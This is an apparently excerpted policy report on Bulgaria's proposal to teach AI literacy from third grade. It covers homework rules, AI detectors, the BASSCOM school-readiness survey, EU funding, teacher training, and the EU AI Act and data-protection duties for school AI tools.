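Bulgaria's education and science minister has been clearer on other occasions. When he presented the readiness survey on 30 June, he said the education system's task was to create clear rules and provide support, with teachers in the leading role. He wanted broad public agreement and warned that a system full of fear does not produce good results. In October he asked for a balance between technology and traditional teaching. These remarks indicate a general approach, but a teacher could not use them to decide whether a particular essay broke the rules.

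Other governments differ in how much they require of schools. Cedefop reports that Greece adopted a ministerial decision in May 2026 that sets conditions for using AI tools in all public secondary schools. Lithuania took a less binding approach in January. The Ministry of Education, Science and Sport's *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026) offers help to schools that want to write their own rules but doesn't require them to. Bulgaria's guidelines are closer to Lithuania's. This approach lets schools adapt quickly, but two neighbouring schools may treat the same homework differently.

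Some teachers want rules as well as advice. In BNR's *We need rules in school, AI can imitate human expression well* (2026), Antoaneta Kalenderova of a private school in Sofia says that pupils often misuse AI. A short national rule could require every teacher to state, for each piece of work, what help is allowed and what the pupil must hand in, and leave the details to each school.

| Task | Help from AI | What the pupil hands in |
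|---|---|---|
| Division practice, grade 4 | None | Every step of the working |
| Reading task, grade 6 | The teacher prints an AI summary | The summary with its omissions marked |
| Essay, grade 10 | Comments on a draft the pupil has written | The draft, the comments and the final essay |

The first two tasks need no chatbot at home. This respects UNESCO's minimum age of 13 and spares families an argument about accounts.

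### Detectors, bans and better tasks

A detector is a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Many early detectors looked at how predictable the words were, since language models tend to choose likely words, as do people with a small vocabulary. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 per cent of these essays to AI, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Using ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays sharply reduced the errors.

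That should worry a Bulgarian school where many pupils speak Turkish or Romani at home. Newer detectors are much better, at least in English. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial program they tested almost never misclassified longer human-written passages as AI-generated. That result may not hold for a short essay in Bulgarian by a twelve-year-old.

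Even a good AI detector will make mistakes if a school uses it often. A teacher who sets 100 pupils ten essays a year receives 1,000. If every pupil is honest and the detector is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, it will wrongly flag about ten essays. The teacher can't check the result, because the detector gives only a probability, and the pupil can't prove that they didn't use AI. A detector's result might justify a conversation with the pupil, but it should never decide a mark or a punishment.

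A school can control its own computers but not the phones pupils use at home, so a ban on AI homework help mainly restrains the pupils who obey it. In Bulgaria, almost half of surveyed pupils use AI for learning daily or several times a week, BNR reported. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the policy four months later.

A ban works much better where a teacher can see the pupils, as in a written test in class without phones. The Turkish experiment is a strong reason to hold such tests regularly. They need not all be formal exams, since five minutes on one problem from last night's homework would often show who can do it.

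The redesigned tasks are meant to make the pupil's thinking visible. МОН suggests that pupils write an essay, have AI write one on the same subject, and compare the two for depth, point of view and creativity. It also suggests that they finish a story AI has begun, or write an essay responding to AI's arguments for or against a position. Pupils could also co-write one part of an assignment with AI and then assess its contribution.

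Pupils can cheat on these tasks too, by asking a chatbot at home for both essays and the comparison. The teacher can make that harder by having pupils write their own essays in class, handing out one printed AI essay and asking pupils to defend their comments aloud. Questioning each of 25 pupils for three minutes takes 75 minutes, nearly two lessons, so a teacher could question the whole class on one important piece of work a term or a few pupils each week.

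МОН proposes new marking criteria for creativity in using AI, critical thinking about its results, ethical use and teamwork. Critical thinking is the easiest to mark fairly, because every pupil can examine the same printed AI answer. A mark for creativity could reward pupils whose parents pay for a better chatbot. A mark for ethics could reward pupils who repeat the teacher's opinion, unless they have to apply a principle to a case. EU law also affects whether a program may do the marking.

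### Measuring AI literacy

A teacher's marks can show what one class has learned, but the ministry also needs to know whether the reform works across the country. Surveying pupils about how confident they feel would cost little, but the results would be misleading. The Turkish pupils who learned less from the ordinary chatbot did not realise it, and a child who trusts every answer may feel very confident.

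A better test might show pupils a short passage about bees and an AI summary with one false statement and one important omission, then ask them to mark both and explain their choices. It should also include an ordinary question about the passage, because a pupil who gets that wrong may have trouble with reading, and the score would then be a poor measure of AI literacy. In the latest PISA, the OECD's international test, 31.3 per cent of 15-year-olds in the EU had weak reading results, according to *Duma*'s November report.

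PISA will test media and AI literacy in 2029, and the AILit Framework will contribute to that test, according to Media and Learning's *OECD and EC Launch AI Literacy Framework for Schools*. The OECD plans to have 15-year-olds work in a simulated online environment with tools such as search, social media and generative AI. This can show what pupils do with a doubtful answer, which a questionnaire about their habits can't.

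If Bulgaria takes part, the results will be a useful baseline but won't show whether AI lessons in primary school work. Most of the pupils who will sit the test were born in 2013 and are in grade 7 in 2026/27, too old for those lessons. PISA has also changed its extra subject in every recent round, so the OECD may never repeat the test with children who had the lessons. And because PISA tests a sample of pupils to compare countries, it doesn't give schools marks for their own classes.

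The European Commission may help sooner. Besides guidance on assessing AI literacy, it intends to propose a certificate for pupils from the next school year, *Duma* reported on 5 November 2026. That would give the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science less than a year to decide what the certificate should prove. If pupils can earn it by defining "algorithm" and ticking a box about responsible use, schools will teach them to do that. A test that requires pupils to find and explain a mistake would take longer to mark, but it would make the certificate more useful to parents and employers.

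Bulgaria could get most of the information it needs from a modest test of its own. The ministry already runs national assessments after grades 4, 7 and 10, and the grade 10 assessment has included a voluntary test of digital competence. Questions on AI would fit there. For younger pupils, the ministry could give a few practical tasks, such as the fruit-sorting machine, to a random sample of classes at the end of grade 4. It should run these tasks once before the lessons begin and keep some of them secret for reuse. Otherwise, it won't be able to tell what the lessons taught from what children would have learned anyway.

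## Preparing teachers and equipment

For the draft amendment to work, primary teachers across the country would need to understand the ideas behind the lessons. For example, a third-grade teacher who runs the lesson with the animal cards has to understand why the penguin breaks the pupils' rule. Teachers of older classes would also need working devices and a working internet connection.

The best evidence of schools' readiness is a study that BASSCOM, the software companies' association, carried out for the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science. Teachers and school leaders rated their equipment highly, but pupils rated it much lower. Most teachers knew about AI's risks, but only about half showed pupils how to check what AI produces.

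### Who took part in the BASSCOM study

From December 2025 to February 2026, 10,038 pupils, 1,767 teachers and 210 school leaders and administrators answered questionnaires. The researchers also held twelve discussion groups, six with pupils and six with teachers and managers together.

Participation was voluntary, so the sample doesn't represent the country, as the researchers point out. The 63 schools were fewer than 3 per cent of Bulgaria's total, and schools already interested in AI had more reason to join. About 42 per cent of the pupils came from Sofia city, Varna and Plovdiv, and three of the country's 28 regions had no pupils in the sample.

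The pupils were also much older than the children who would start AI lessons under the draft. Only 4.3 per cent, or roughly 430, were under 12, while 60 per cent were 15 or older. The teachers' answers are more relevant to starting lessons in third grade, because about 31 per cent of the teachers taught in the primary stage.

The survey covered 210 people, of whom 40 were principals and 106 were deputy principals. The rest included accountants, secretaries and computer administrators. BNR reported that all 210 were principals.

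BASSCOM's members sell software and could profit from some of the recommendations, such as central licences for AI tools. This is a reason to examine those recommendations closely. But the researchers also reported results that don't help sell software, including weak school rules and pupils who let AI do their work.

### Five kinds of readiness

The researchers define readiness as a school's ability to use AI in a lasting, safe and educationally meaningful way. They divide it into five kinds:

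- **Technological:** devices, internet, accounts, security and maintenance.
- **Organisational:** a school's AI policy, staff roles, money and communication with parents.
- **Pedagogical:** what teachers know about AI and how they use it in lessons and assessment.
- **Ethical:** data protection, age limits and procedures for reporting misuse.
- **Pupil:** what pupils understand about AI, how they use it and whether they can control that use.

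Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, and each index is the average rating for a group of statements. For example, a pupil who gave 3 for the school's devices, 2 for its internet, 4 for having a personal profile and 4 for the safety of school accounts would score 3.25 for technological access. This is also the average score for all pupils in the study.

The researchers call a score below 3 "basic", from 3 to 3.99 "functional" and 4 or more "integrated". The labels are less firm than they sound, because they rest on opinions and nobody inspected the schools. In the researchers' model, a technologically "integrated" school has licensed AI tools, but reliable electronic registers and school email accounts can help a teacher's score reach that level.

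| Index | Pupils | Teachers | Leaders and administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | 3.25 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| Organisational | Not asked | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| Pedagogical: knowledge of AI | Not asked | 4.20 | No index |
| Pedagogical: practice | Not asked | 3.62 | No index |
| Ethical | 2.98 (guidance from school) | 3.97 | 3.27 |
| Pupil: critical AI literacy | 4.12 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Pupil: self-regulation | 3.66 | Not asked | Not asked |
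| Pupil: letting AI do the work (lower is better) | 2.70 | Not asked | Not asked |

The ethics scores are hard to compare across groups because teachers rated some of their own habits, such as respecting authorship, while leaders mostly rated the school's rules and procedures. Leaders gave only 2.92 to the statement that their school had a procedure for reporting misuse.

### The gap between pupils and teachers

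Teachers rated their school's internet 4.27 and school leaders rated it 4.49, but pupils rated it 2.86. For devices, teachers gave a rating of 4.26, leaders 4.44 and pupils 3.02. In all 57 schools where the researchers could compare pupils' and teachers' technology ratings, pupils gave lower ratings than teachers, by an average of 1.14 points.

Differences between the questions explain part of this gap. The teachers' index includes electronic registers, which teachers rated at 4.89 and pupils did not rate. Teachers also judged whether the school had enough devices for work, while pupils judged whether they could use AI on a school device when they needed to. But the questions about the internet are more alike, and the gap there is wider, at 1.41 points.

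Both groups may be right, because a school can own good computers but keep them in a room that a history class can never book. Pupils in the discussion groups said that equipment officially existed but they had no access to it. Some described machines too old for modern online services, while others said their school had a device for every pupil.

The researchers recommend measuring access in the classroom during lessons. This would be more useful to the ministry than an inventory because the new outcomes are about what pupils can do.

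### What teachers know and what they do

Teachers rated their knowledge of AI's risks, such as invented facts, at 4.47. But only 49 per cent agreed that they show pupils how to check AI content critically, and 26 per cent disagreed. Fewer than half felt confident managing pupils' use of AI in class. Of the study's findings, these matter most for the draft amendment because checking facts is central to what the ombudsman wants pupils to learn.

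The practice score of 3.62 makes the situation look slightly better than it is. Two of its nine statements cover what teachers know about risks and unsuitable tasks, and teachers rated both highly. The other seven average about 3.4.

Primary teachers scored 3.43 for practice, compared with 3.71 for teachers of grades 8 to 12. The lower score isn't necessarily a weakness, because a teacher who sensibly keeps chatbots away from seven-year-olds will score low on setting projects with AI. The ministry shouldn't try to raise the score by having younger children use AI more.

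Experience made a larger difference. Teachers with more than twenty years in the job scored 3.39, and those with up to five years scored 3.83. The more experienced group made up 43 per cent of the teachers, so a national programme can't rely on enthusiastic young teachers.

Teachers lack courses, but what the courses cover also matters. About 62 per cent of teachers said they had taken part in training or exchanged experience on AI in education, but a smaller share showed pupils how to check AI output. Many teachers use AI mainly to prepare exercises and plan lessons, and a course on those uses wouldn't prepare them to teach children about AI.

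Schools also do more to encourage experiments with AI than to organise them. Among school leaders, 94 per cent agreed that teachers who take the initiative get support, but only 39 per cent agreed that their school had internal rules on AI. Teachers rated the statement that designated mentors or coordinators help them at 3.51, the lowest score in their organisational index.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

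The figure of nearly 95 per cent for pupils who use AI for learning includes everyone except the 5.3 per cent who answered "never". Another 47 per cent answered "sometimes", which could mean only a couple of times a year, while 29 per cent used AI several times a week and 18 per cent used it every day.

BNR described the survey as nationwide, but the respondents were volunteers, most of them teenagers, so the figure can't be applied to all Bulgarian pupils. It is believable for older pupils in the participating schools, but it gives almost no information about nine-year-olds and is therefore a poor argument for starting in third grade.

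Survey results also depend on how questions are worded and which pupils are asked. In the BASSCOM study, 48 per cent of pupils used AI at least several times a week, compared with 88 per cent in the Google and Livity survey, but the BASSCOM pupils had a wider range of ages and were asked only about using AI for learning.

Other answers are stronger evidence for AI lessons. Only 6.5 per cent of pupils had learned to use AI from school or teachers, while 56 per cent had taught themselves and 17 per cent had learned from TikTok or YouTube. More than half did not know whether their school had rules on AI. 27 per cent agreed that they learned specifically about AI in at least one subject. If schools interested in AI were more likely to volunteer, the national share is probably lower.

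The study also links frequent use with worse habits. Daily users scored 3.56 for letting AI do their work and only 3.10 for self-regulation, the ability to judge when to rely on themselves. But two of the three statements in the self-regulation index are about letting AI do the work, scored in reverse, so the researchers were largely counting the same answers twice. A single survey also can't show whether daily use causes the habit or pupils who dislike homework use AI more often.

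### BASSCOM's recommendations

The researchers want the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science to begin with a short national framework of rules. Each school would then have an AI policy of two or three pages, a coordinator or small team, and a procedure for incidents. Pupils would help write the rules, which is realistic because many of those surveyed proposed sensible ones, such as no AI in tests.

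The researchers recommend that teacher training move from general digital skills to specific classroom tasks, such as managing AI in a lesson and designing homework that shows a pupil's own thinking. They also want separate training for primary teachers and long-serving teachers, and a bank of sample tasks for each subject and stage. The lessons on sfi.mon.bg could form part of that bank.

The survey supports the advice on training. Of the leaders who gave a usable answer about the help they needed from the ministry and other institutions, 45 per cent asked for training and 29 per cent for central licences or approved tools. Central licences could help poorer schools, but the ministry should compare them with other uses of the money.

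### The 126-million-euro digital project

The ministry's digital project is the most obvious source of money for teacher training. According to Fakti, ministry officials Filip Ivanov and Vladimir Stanchev said the money comes from the European Social Fund Plus, which supports employment, education and social inclusion.

The ministry plans to introduce its tools in phases. AI would help teachers with administration, adapt content to individual pupils and analyse data to detect learning difficulties early. The project also includes cybersecurity, a large training programme for teachers, and clubs where pupils can develop digital and social skills. Every teacher and pupil already has a single username for the ministry's services.

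Stanchev and Ivanov did not say how many training places there would be or how spending would be divided between software and teachers. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the proposal would mainly fund training or software.

Some of the planned functions resemble those in Digital Backpack, the ministry's online learning platform. According to the BASSCOM study, the platform can already generate tests and identify learning difficulties. Officials should explain what the new money would pay for beyond what the platform already does.

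The total is modest when divided among schools. All 2,271 state and municipal schools could apply for an earlier equipment grant, according to BTA's *Schools Can Apply for Grants for Building STEM Environment*. Bulgaria has roughly 700,000 pupils.

| 126 million euros divided by | Over four years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,271 schools | About €55,500 per school | About €13,900 |
| About 700,000 pupils | About €180 per pupil | About €45 |

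Schools won't receive these sums in cash, because the ministry will spend part of the money on national systems. 45 euros a year could pay for software and some training, but not for regularly replacing every pupil's laptop. The project would take about 13 per cent of the 2021–2027 budget of the Education Programme, the national programme for EU education funds. That budget is 964.9 million euros, according to eufunds.bg.

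The timetable is tight because EU rules generally allow programmes from the 2021–2027 budget to fund work only until the end of 2029. A four-year project that began after January 2026 would have to finish early or use other money for its last months. In summer 2026, BTA's *World Bank Backs Implementation of Data Analysis System in Some 200 Bulgarian Schools* described funding for Digital Transformation of School Education, apparently the same project, as still to come.

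Training for the first teachers needn't wait. In April 2026 the caretaker government approved 24 national education programmes worth more than 115 million euros for the next school year (BTA, *24 Education Programmes to Get State Funding Next School Year*, 2026). They include programmes for teachers' qualifications and for school technology. The government's announcement did not mention training on AI, but it would fit well in these programmes.

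### Lessons from earlier programmes

Bulgaria has found it easier to buy equipment than to change teaching. In March 2021 the ministry planned to buy 80,000 laptops and tablets so pupils could keep learning during emergencies such as the pandemic. The project had a budget of about 110 million leva (56 million euros), according to BTA's *Ministry Unveils Projects for Education in Emergencies and Inclusive Learning*.

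The OECD later evaluated that project and found that it had made the education system more resilient to disruption. Changing teaching methods and involving parents proved harder, and many teachers needed more advanced training. Better Internet for Kids' *Bulgaria's Equal Access to School Education in Times of Crisis Project* summarises these findings. Devices from 2021 are now about five years old, so schools may have to replace some of them just as AI lessons begin.

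In a larger building programme that followed, the ministry signed 2,227 contracts worth 285.7 million euros for STEM centres and technology classrooms, or about 128,000 euros each. Nearly 500 centres had opened when BTA published *Education Ministry Implements 2,457 Projects Financed by Recovery and Resilience Plan*, and all were due by 31 May 2026. In October, Georgi Valchev of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science presented the new lesson platform partly as a way to put the centres to meaningful use, though it would have been better to plan the lessons before building the centres.

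Curriculum changes can be just as slow to reach classrooms. The 2015 Act organised general education around key competences. Ten years later, the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science issued terms for an EU-funded project to improve general education through the "effective application" of a competence-based model, which suggests that teachers had not yet changed how they teach.

The slow pace matters because many pupils lack basic skills. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, about half of Bulgarian 15-year-olds fell below the basic level in reading and mathematics. AI training that also helps teachers explain a text or a calculation would be more useful to these pupils than a separate course on chatbots.

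### Training the first teachers

To start in third grade, the ministry could train two teachers in every school, so that lessons continue if one is ill or leaves. That would take at most 4,542 training places, and fewer in practice because some schools have no primary classes. At 500 euros a place, a high estimate for a short course, the training would cost about 2.3 million euros, less than 2 per cent of the digital project.

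Time for training is harder to find than money. A useful course might take two days, a few weeks apart. On the first day, teachers would work through the animal cards as pupils do and predict what a class will misunderstand. They would then teach the lesson at school and bring ten pupils' answers to the second day, when the group would decide which children had understood. A trainer could tell from those answers, but not from a certificate of attendance, whether the lesson had worked.

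Teachers also need someone nearby they can ask for help. In March 2026 Bulgaria and Slovakia launched a joint project to form teams of "digital leaders", who will develop lessons and support colleagues. The EU pays for it and the OECD runs it, according to BTA's *Schools in Bulgaria to Form "Digital Leader" Teams to Support ICT Integration* (2026). The partners also plan a lasting funding model and a legal basis for the role of school technology coordinator.

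This addresses one of the main weaknesses in the BASSCOM study. A small team is safer than a single coordinator, who can easily end up repairing printers. But the ministry would have to reduce the team's teaching hours or pay for the extra work. Otherwise, schools may add the "digital leader" role to the duties of their busiest teachers.

### Schools with the fewest resources

In a 2025 analysis cited in the readiness study, the World Bank found "systemic gaps" in how Bulgarian institutions coordinate AI in education and how the state funds it long term. It warned that pupils in small settlements and vulnerable groups could miss out on technological progress despite the national programmes. The ombudsman also raised the issue of inequality in her opinion on the draft.

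The BASSCOM study found large differences in pupils' technological access, even among volunteers. About a third of pupils fell into the "basic" group and 29 per cent into the "integrated" group. The study can't show how large the problem is, because so many of its pupils came from three regions with big cities.

Equal spending would not close the gap between city and village schools. A large city school may have its own computer administrator, while a village school may share one with other schools or wait for a technician to visit. If both receive twenty laptops, the village school will probably have fewer working ones after three years. The ministry could provide a shared technician for small schools and pay for substitutes while their teachers train.

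Better data could help the ministry choose where to begin. The World Bank is helping it introduce a dashboard in about 200 schools that summarises education indicators for each school and region, and will train teams to use it, BTA reported. That is only about 9 per cent of state and municipal schools. If the ministry mostly chooses schools that already keep good records, it will learn less about the schools that most need help.

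### Likely failures and their first signs

The ministry's own reports could hide many of the likely problems, since officials usually count courses and purchases. The following signs would be harder to miss:

| Failure | How it would happen | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training on paper only | Teachers collect certificates but never try the lesson | More teachers complete courses, but the share who show pupils how to check AI content doesn't rise |
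| Unmaintained devices | EU money buys equipment and nobody budgets for repairs | The inventory stays the same, but fewer devices start during an unannounced check |
| Unequal access | Well-staffed schools apply first and use the tools most | The national average improves while village schools fall further behind |
| Dependence on one enthusiast | Colleagues leave AI to a single teacher | AI lessons disappear from the class register when that teacher leaves |

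The ministry could look for all four problems by visiting about 100 randomly chosen schools each year. At each school, an inspector could start twenty devices, ask a class to open a web page, read the register, and ask pupils to explain the mistake in a printed AI answer. That sample would be large enough to estimate the share of schools with a given problem to within about ten percentage points, and it would include schools that would not volunteer for a survey about AI.

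## Choosing safe tools and meeting data and AI law

Ombudsman Velislava Delcheva supported the draft amendment and asked the ministry to consider drawing up a list of certified and safe AI tools for schools. EU law restricts some uses of AI in schools and governs how schools handle pupils' data. But it doesn't provide a safety certificate for ordinary classroom chatbots, so the ministry would have to set its own criteria for the list.

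### The ombudsman's opinion

In her opinion of 24 April 2026, Delcheva called the draft a timely and necessary step. She thought AI could help pupils with research and creative work and improve feedback between them and their teachers, as long as it supported learning rather than replaced it.

The summary from the Bulgarian Ombudsman's office also lists the risks she saw. The digital divide between schools and regions could widen. Teachers would need good training and support, and schools adequate equipment. Pupils might plagiarise or come to depend on the technology. Their personal data would need protection, and there was no clear way to assess the new skills.

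Besides the list of tools, Delcheva recommended extra rules on child protection, transparency and human oversight. She also wanted schools to take a comprehensive approach to mental health, including programmes that teach social and emotional skills, to help children adapt to a fast-changing digital environment.

Ordinance No. 5 is the wrong place for much of this, because learning outcomes can't specify which chatbot a school should buy or who must check its results. The ministry could accept all her recommendations without changing the draft's outcomes.

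Neither Delcheva's office nor BTA reports a reply from the ministry. If she submitted her opinion to the public consultation, the ministry should have answered it in its table of accepted and rejected proposals.

She also wrote that the draft largely agreed with UNESCO's guidance and with the EU AI Act, which she described as defining education as a high-risk sector. That description is too broad, because education is one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III, and only certain uses within each area are high-risk.

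### Which uses are high-risk

The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A school doesn't take on high-risk duties just by using AI. The four uses in education are on the list because they can determine the course of a person's education and career (European Commission, *Recital 56*).

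The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a help page for people applying the Act, gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Listed use | High-risk example | Example outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting or assigning pupils | Software that assigns children to public schools by address, free places and siblings | A chatbot that answers general questions about admission |
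| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes marks for tests that count towards the final result | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the pupil uses |
| Assessing the right level of education | Software that recommends a beginner or advanced class | A study of national trends that decides nothing about individuals |
| Detecting prohibited behaviour in tests | Face and keystroke monitoring during an exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

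The last row matters for the AI detectors some teachers use on essays. By the same reasoning, a detector that checks homework is probably outside the fourth use. It may still be inaccurate, and if a school let the detector's score lower a final mark, that could come under the second use instead.

A supplier can't take a system off the list by having a teacher approve each result, because the European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose. Four exemptions cover systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. For example, software that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording can qualify.

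None of these exemptions applies if a listed system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, as many AI systems used in schools do. However, profiling doesn't make a system high-risk if its purpose isn't on the list.

The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft for comment in May 2026. It warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change, so a school should treat them as good evidence of how regulators will read the Act, but not as a final ruling.

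### Banned uses

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school couldn't use a camera system that detects which pupils look bored, even if their parents agreed. A system that qualifies for an exception may still be classed as high-risk.

The ban limits how schools could respond to Delcheva's concern about mental health. Constant monitoring of pupils' moods would be hard to justify as medical or safety work. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that infers a pupil's mood from an essay is probably outside the ban. It would still collect very sensitive information about a child.

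Another ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the ban includes image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Before a class uses an image generator, the school should ask the supplier how it prevents such material and what happens when someone reports a failure.

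### What suppliers and schools must do

The supplier of a high-risk system has most of the legal duties. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also make the system accessible to people with disabilities and prove on request that it complies, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

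Suppliers of AI systems for education generally carry out the required assessment themselves. The 2026 amendment lists the types of system that outside assessors can apply to certify, including biometric systems and regulated products, but it has no category for education. A "certified" tool on Delcheva's list would therefore need a national or private scheme with its own tests and funding.

Schools have duties as users of high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They must:

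- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months;
- tell people when the system helps make decisions about them;
- stop using it and report the problem if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

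A public authority must also register its use of a high-risk system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. State and municipal schools probably count as public authorities, but the ministry could state this clearly so that more than 2,000 head teachers don't have to work it out themselves.

An organisation that uses an AI system can count as its supplier under the law, with duties that few schools could meet. This applies if the organisation puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, which the ministry should consider before branding tools from its planned national digital system. A school can also become a supplier by changing an ordinary chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, such as deciding who gets into an advanced class.

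### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties no longer start on 2 August 2026, the date given in older guides. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 and missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review confirms that the postponement covers education.

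| Date | What applies to schools and their suppliers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition and the first duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for the four high-risk uses in education |
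| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties for education are still about a year away. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date, but these duties are an exception.

The last date leaves a gap. If a supplier launches a marking system in September 2027, municipal schools could use it for almost three years before the duties apply, unless the supplier significantly changes the design. An almost identical system launched in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. The ministry could close this gap in its own purchases by requiring compliance in every new contract.

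Any school whose staff use AI for work, even if only to make worksheets, must already take measures to support their AI literacy. The European Union softened this duty in July 2026. Before then, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course would be a reasonable start, especially if it covered what teachers must not type into a chatbot.

### Pupils' personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in full, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Personal data includes a pupil's name, marks, voice and conversations with a chatbot. A school must have a legal basis for using such data, collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, keep it secure and tell families what it does with the data.

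Consent is one possible legal basis for processing pupils' data. Bulgaria's Personal Data Protection Act requires a parent or guardian to consent for children under 14. The GDPR sets the age of digital consent at 16 but allows countries to set it as low as 13. Most children turn 14 in the year they enter grade 8, so services that rely on consent would need it from parents for most pupils in basic education.

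This age is separate from the minimum age for using chatbots, which UNESCO recommends setting at 13. A supplier may set a higher age in its own terms. Not every school record needs a parent's signature, since a state school usually keeps marks and absences because the law gives it that task. Consent is also a poor basis for compulsory work, because a pupil who expects a bad mark for refusing isn't freely agreeing.

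When a company handles pupils' data for a school, the two need a contract that lets the company use the data only as the school instructs. The contract should say where the data is stored, when the company will delete it and whether anyone outside the EU can see it. It should also stop the company from using pupils' conversations to train its models.

A teacher who pastes an essay into a personal chatbot account bypasses all of this. Removing the pupil's name helps, but the essay may still mention the pupil's village, family or illness. Replacing names with codes such as "Pupil 17" also helps, but the essay is still personal data for the school as long as the school can match the codes to the pupils.

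Before starting a riskier plan, a school must assess the likely harm in a data protection impact assessment. It would almost certainly need one to make predictions about many children. A village school can't be expected to write a good assessment alone, so the ministry should prepare sample assessments for common tools that schools could adapt.

### A chatbot that explains fractions

Suppose a grade 5 class asks why 1/3 + 1/4 isn't 2/7, and a chatbot draws two bars, divides each into twelfths and shows that the answer is 7/12. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, tutoring systems that give feedback and adjust the difficulty are generally not high-risk, because they don't make final decisions about a pupil's education.

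Under the Act, using AI to evaluate learning outcomes is high-risk even when the results serve "to steer the learning process" (quoted in Limante, 2026, a presentation on AI in education). A chatbot that finds a pupil's weak points and chooses the next exercise arguably does this. The Commission sensibly treats only final decisions and the marks that feed into them as high-risk, but a court could read the Act more strictly.

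The school can avoid most of the difficulty by not using the chatbot's reports for grading. In one European Commission example, a learning assistant is high-risk because teachers use its end-of-unit reports when deciding grades, even though it also gives ordinary feedback.

These pupils are below UNESCO's minimum age, so the teacher would operate the chatbot and could avoid sharing any pupil data by leaving out names. Giving pupils individual accounts would require a contract with the supplier and a clear legal basis. The supplier would also have to make clear that pupils are talking to a machine.

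### A system that proposes final marks

A system that reads a year's tests and proposes a final mark is high-risk, even if the teacher can change every proposal. Until December 2027 the school may use it without meeting the high-risk duties, but data protection law already applies.

People have a right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. Final marks can affect admission to a secondary school, so the teacher has to check each proposed mark before approving it. A teacher who approves 120 marks in ten minutes spends five seconds on each, which is too short for a real review.

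The Commission's draft exempts software that only calculates a weighted average after the teacher has marked every test, because this is a narrow procedural task. It also exempts a tool that looks for inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given, provided a person investigates them. Checking for inconsistencies is a better use of AI here, because the teacher judges the work before seeing the software's output. Schools have little to gain from automating the final mark when these safer tools would save much of the same time.

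### A system that flags pupils likely to drop out

Dropout prediction is the hardest of the four cases. Such a system uses marks, absences and perhaps family circumstances to predict whether a child will leave school early, so it clearly profiles pupils. But predicting dropout isn't one of the four listed uses, and the Commission's examples don't cover it.

A school's duties can depend on what it intends to do with a prediction. If a flag only prompts a teacher to call the family, the system is probably not high-risk. The European Commission treats software that tracks pupils' engagement and progress for teachers as permitted. If the school uses the same prediction to move a pupil to an easier programme, the system is assessing the right level of education for that pupil, which is the third listed high-risk use.

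The legal category doesn't reliably show how much harm these predictions can do. A false alarm can lead teachers to expect less of a child, and village children may get more false alarms, as they did in the grade 10 exercise. The ministry has recommended this kind of prediction since 2024, so it should publish an impact assessment before expanding its use and check the errors separately for towns and villages. Schools should also delete old flags, so that a bad term in grade 5 doesn't still count against a pupil in grade 10.

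### A lesson about AI without software

The AI Act does not apply to the lesson with the animal cards because the lesson uses no AI system. Teaching children of any age how machines learn is not a high-risk use. The school protects pupils' written answers like any other schoolwork.

That changes if the teacher photographs the answers and asks a chatbot to mark them. The school then needs a legal basis and a contract for processing the data, and if the marks count towards the final result, the use is also high-risk. In the first third-grade lessons, teachers can avoid these requirements by keeping the answers on paper.

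### An approved list or free choice

The safety argument for Delcheva's list is strong because a few specialists can test a tool properly and read its contract, while most head teachers have nobody who can do either. In June 2026, BNR reported on a private school in Sofia that was confidently introducing AI, but also on research at Sofia University that found teachers unprepared for innovative teaching. Letting schools choose their own tools suits schools like the private one much better than schools with unprepared teachers. But one bad decision about what goes on the list would affect every school that trusts it.

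A list also saves staff time. If each of Bulgaria's 2,271 state and municipal schools spent ten hours checking the same tool, they would use more than 22,000 hours in total. A central team could spend 200 hours on it and do a better job. The ministry could also negotiate a single price, though it might pay for licences that many teachers never use.

Schools can adopt new tools faster when they choose for themselves. A supplier may replace the model behind a chatbot several times in a school year, so a check done in September may be out of date by spring. Bulgaria's textbook approval system works for books, which stay the same after printing, but it would work badly for AI tools.

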